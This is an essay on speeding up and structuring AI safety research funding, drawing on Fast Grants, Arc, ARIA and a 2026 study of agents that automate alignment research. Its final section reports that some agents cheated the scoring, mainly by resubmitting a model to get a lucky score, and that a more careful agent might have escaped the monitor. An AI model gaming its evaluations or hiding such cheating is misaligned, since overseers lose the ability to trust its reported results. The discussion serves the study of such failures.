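During 2020 the founders raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants from over 6,000 applications. Their 20 reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours reviewing, which comes to a combined four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read every funded proposal, but they did not have to agree, because the founders worried more about missing good work than about looking silly. Even so, the founders don't recommend 48-hour decisions in all circumstances.

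When the founders of Fast Grants surveyed recipients, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. These are the opinions of people the founders had funded. The founders suspect that most recipients would eventually have found the money elsewhere, and their best guess is that Fast Grants brought some important work forward by perhaps six months.

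Quick funding decisions did not always lead to quick research. Fast Grants paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. AI safety projects rarely need that kind of approval, but hiring or getting access to a company's models can delay them just as long.

The Alignment Project's wait of about 7.7 months means that, over a six-month project, the reasons for choosing a topic are on average 10.7 months old. If nothing else delayed the team, a two-week wait would reduce that average to 3.5 months. For a 24-month project, it would fall from 19.7 months to 12.5, so a shorter wait helps short projects more, proportionally.

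Two AI safety funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, have used "speculation grants", which let many individuals each approve a grant alone. One commenter in the forum thread *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* calls this the fastest way they know of to decide grants. Another participant worries more about late decisions than slow ones, since applicants suffer most from not knowing. By that standard, a funder that promises an answer in three months and delivers on time does better than one that promises two weeks and takes six.

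### Letting researchers change their aims

Fast Grants recipients could spend the money on any plausible research related to COVID-19, and had only to send the funder a paragraph a month and publish their results openly. Most grants are much stricter. In the founders' survey, 78% of respondents would have changed their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely, and 62% would have worked outside their usual field. These hypothetical answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but they suggest that grant rules kept many of these scientists on older plans.

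The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation in California that Collison helped to launch in 2021, goes further. Fortune (2023) reports that it gives scientists eight years of funding that isn't tied to a particular project, so they can change course without asking permission. The founders had $650 million in pledges from more than a dozen other donors. Few funders of AI safety could afford this, and a public agency would struggle to explain to auditors what it had bought. The funder also has to choose the right people, because it gives up most of its power to redirect them.

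### The case for steady money

Critics of flexible funding also take their best example from the pandemic. The Fast Grants founders concede that their scheme did not affect how soon vaccines arrived, although vaccines mattered more than anything else in the response. Those vaccines relied on basic science that some researchers had pursued for decades. Three NIH grants to the University of Texas at Austin before 2020 helped produce a stabilised version of the virus's spike protein, which both Moderna and BioNTech used. A funder that moved its money every year to the most urgent problem might well have dropped that work.

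Frequent changes also favour groups that already have staff. ARIA planned to notify its cybersecurity teams by 31 July and have them start on 1 September, which is easy for a company with idle engineers but hard for a university that has to advertise a post. Fast Grants reviewers gave no credit for an institution's reputation, yet a large fraction of the money went to people at the top twenty institutions. The founders had expected more of the winners to come from elsewhere. Part of the reason may be that applicants had to be working on COVID-19 already.

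Work that follows the newest model can go out of date as quickly as a priority list. The machine learning work that ARIA cancelled is an example, since Dalrymple came to expect the next general models to do much of it anyway. A small team that retrains this year's model to fix a weakness may find that the developer's next release has already fixed it.

Steady money does not require a fixed topic, however, as Arc's eight-year terms show. A funder can also put long and short projects in one portfolio, so that neither kind has to meet the other's deadlines. ARIA does this within Safeguarded AI, where the tools are long-term bets on theory and infrastructure, and the application teams work with whatever AI can do at the time.

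How to divide the money depends partly on how quickly the reasons for a topic change. If premises keep changing at the rate found between the two Singapore editions (6 of 23 topics in 14 months), the share that has changed after *t* months is:

1 − (17/23)^(*t*/14)

When a 24-month Alignment Project grant ends, its topic is 31.7 months old, and the formula gives about a 50% chance that the topic's premise has changed. For a six-month project that starts two weeks after the call opens, the chance is 13%. These figures are rough, and a changed premise does not always make a project worthless. A funder could estimate a separate rate of change for each topic and offer long grants where the rate is low and short ones where it is high. The economics of incentives, the topic of one Alignment Project grant, would probably suit a long grant, and a study of how today's coding agents cheat would probably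 suit a short one.

A funder should also ask whether someone else will do the work anyway. ARIA dropped the machine learning for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to anything that AI companies need for their own products. It can favour long or short projects, because companies have little reason to pay for theory that may take ten years, and they may neglect an urgent test that would make their models look bad.

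If few people work on a problem, short grants will mostly go to researchers who already know the subject. Multi-year salaries would bring in others. A funder that wants a field to exist in five years may therefore have to accept that some of the work will go out of date.

### Research that takes days

Shorter projects would be less likely to go out of date, and AI agents may be able to shorten some research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study for Anthropic published in August, tested this on ten known failures of language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce these failures.

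For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a method down, and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

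(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on the benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the values together, a method that improved results on two benchmarks by half and left a third unchanged scored zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one test. Methods also failed if they clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

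The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours on a method for the same benchmarks. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

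The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. The costs are easier to compare. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full 48-hour search by five agents costs $960, excluding the graphics processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour.

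A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, most of them because an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents did not try very hard to hide what they did, and one that tried harder might have succeeded.

The agents needed benchmarks that people had already built and checked. New problems, which are the ones old priority lists miss, have none. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to show up only when models work for days at a time, which would slow every attempt. For research without a clear test, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the output could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then trust a model that they had failed to make safe.

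Agents can also become anchored to one approach. On flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach that dominates the published research, and on power-seeking 95% were. On two other failures, they switched when another approach scored better. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. For problems with good benchmarks, this is a reason for a funding call to specify the failure and its tests but not the method.

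If research of this kind becomes normal, most of the delay will come from the funder. When a 48-hour search follows a 7.7-month wait for funding, the reasons for running it are 7.8 months old by the time it finishes. Funders could pay for the tests in advance and rerun the search whenever an important model comes out. Each rerun would cost about as much as a day of one researcher's time. Someone would still have to replace any tests that had become too easy.
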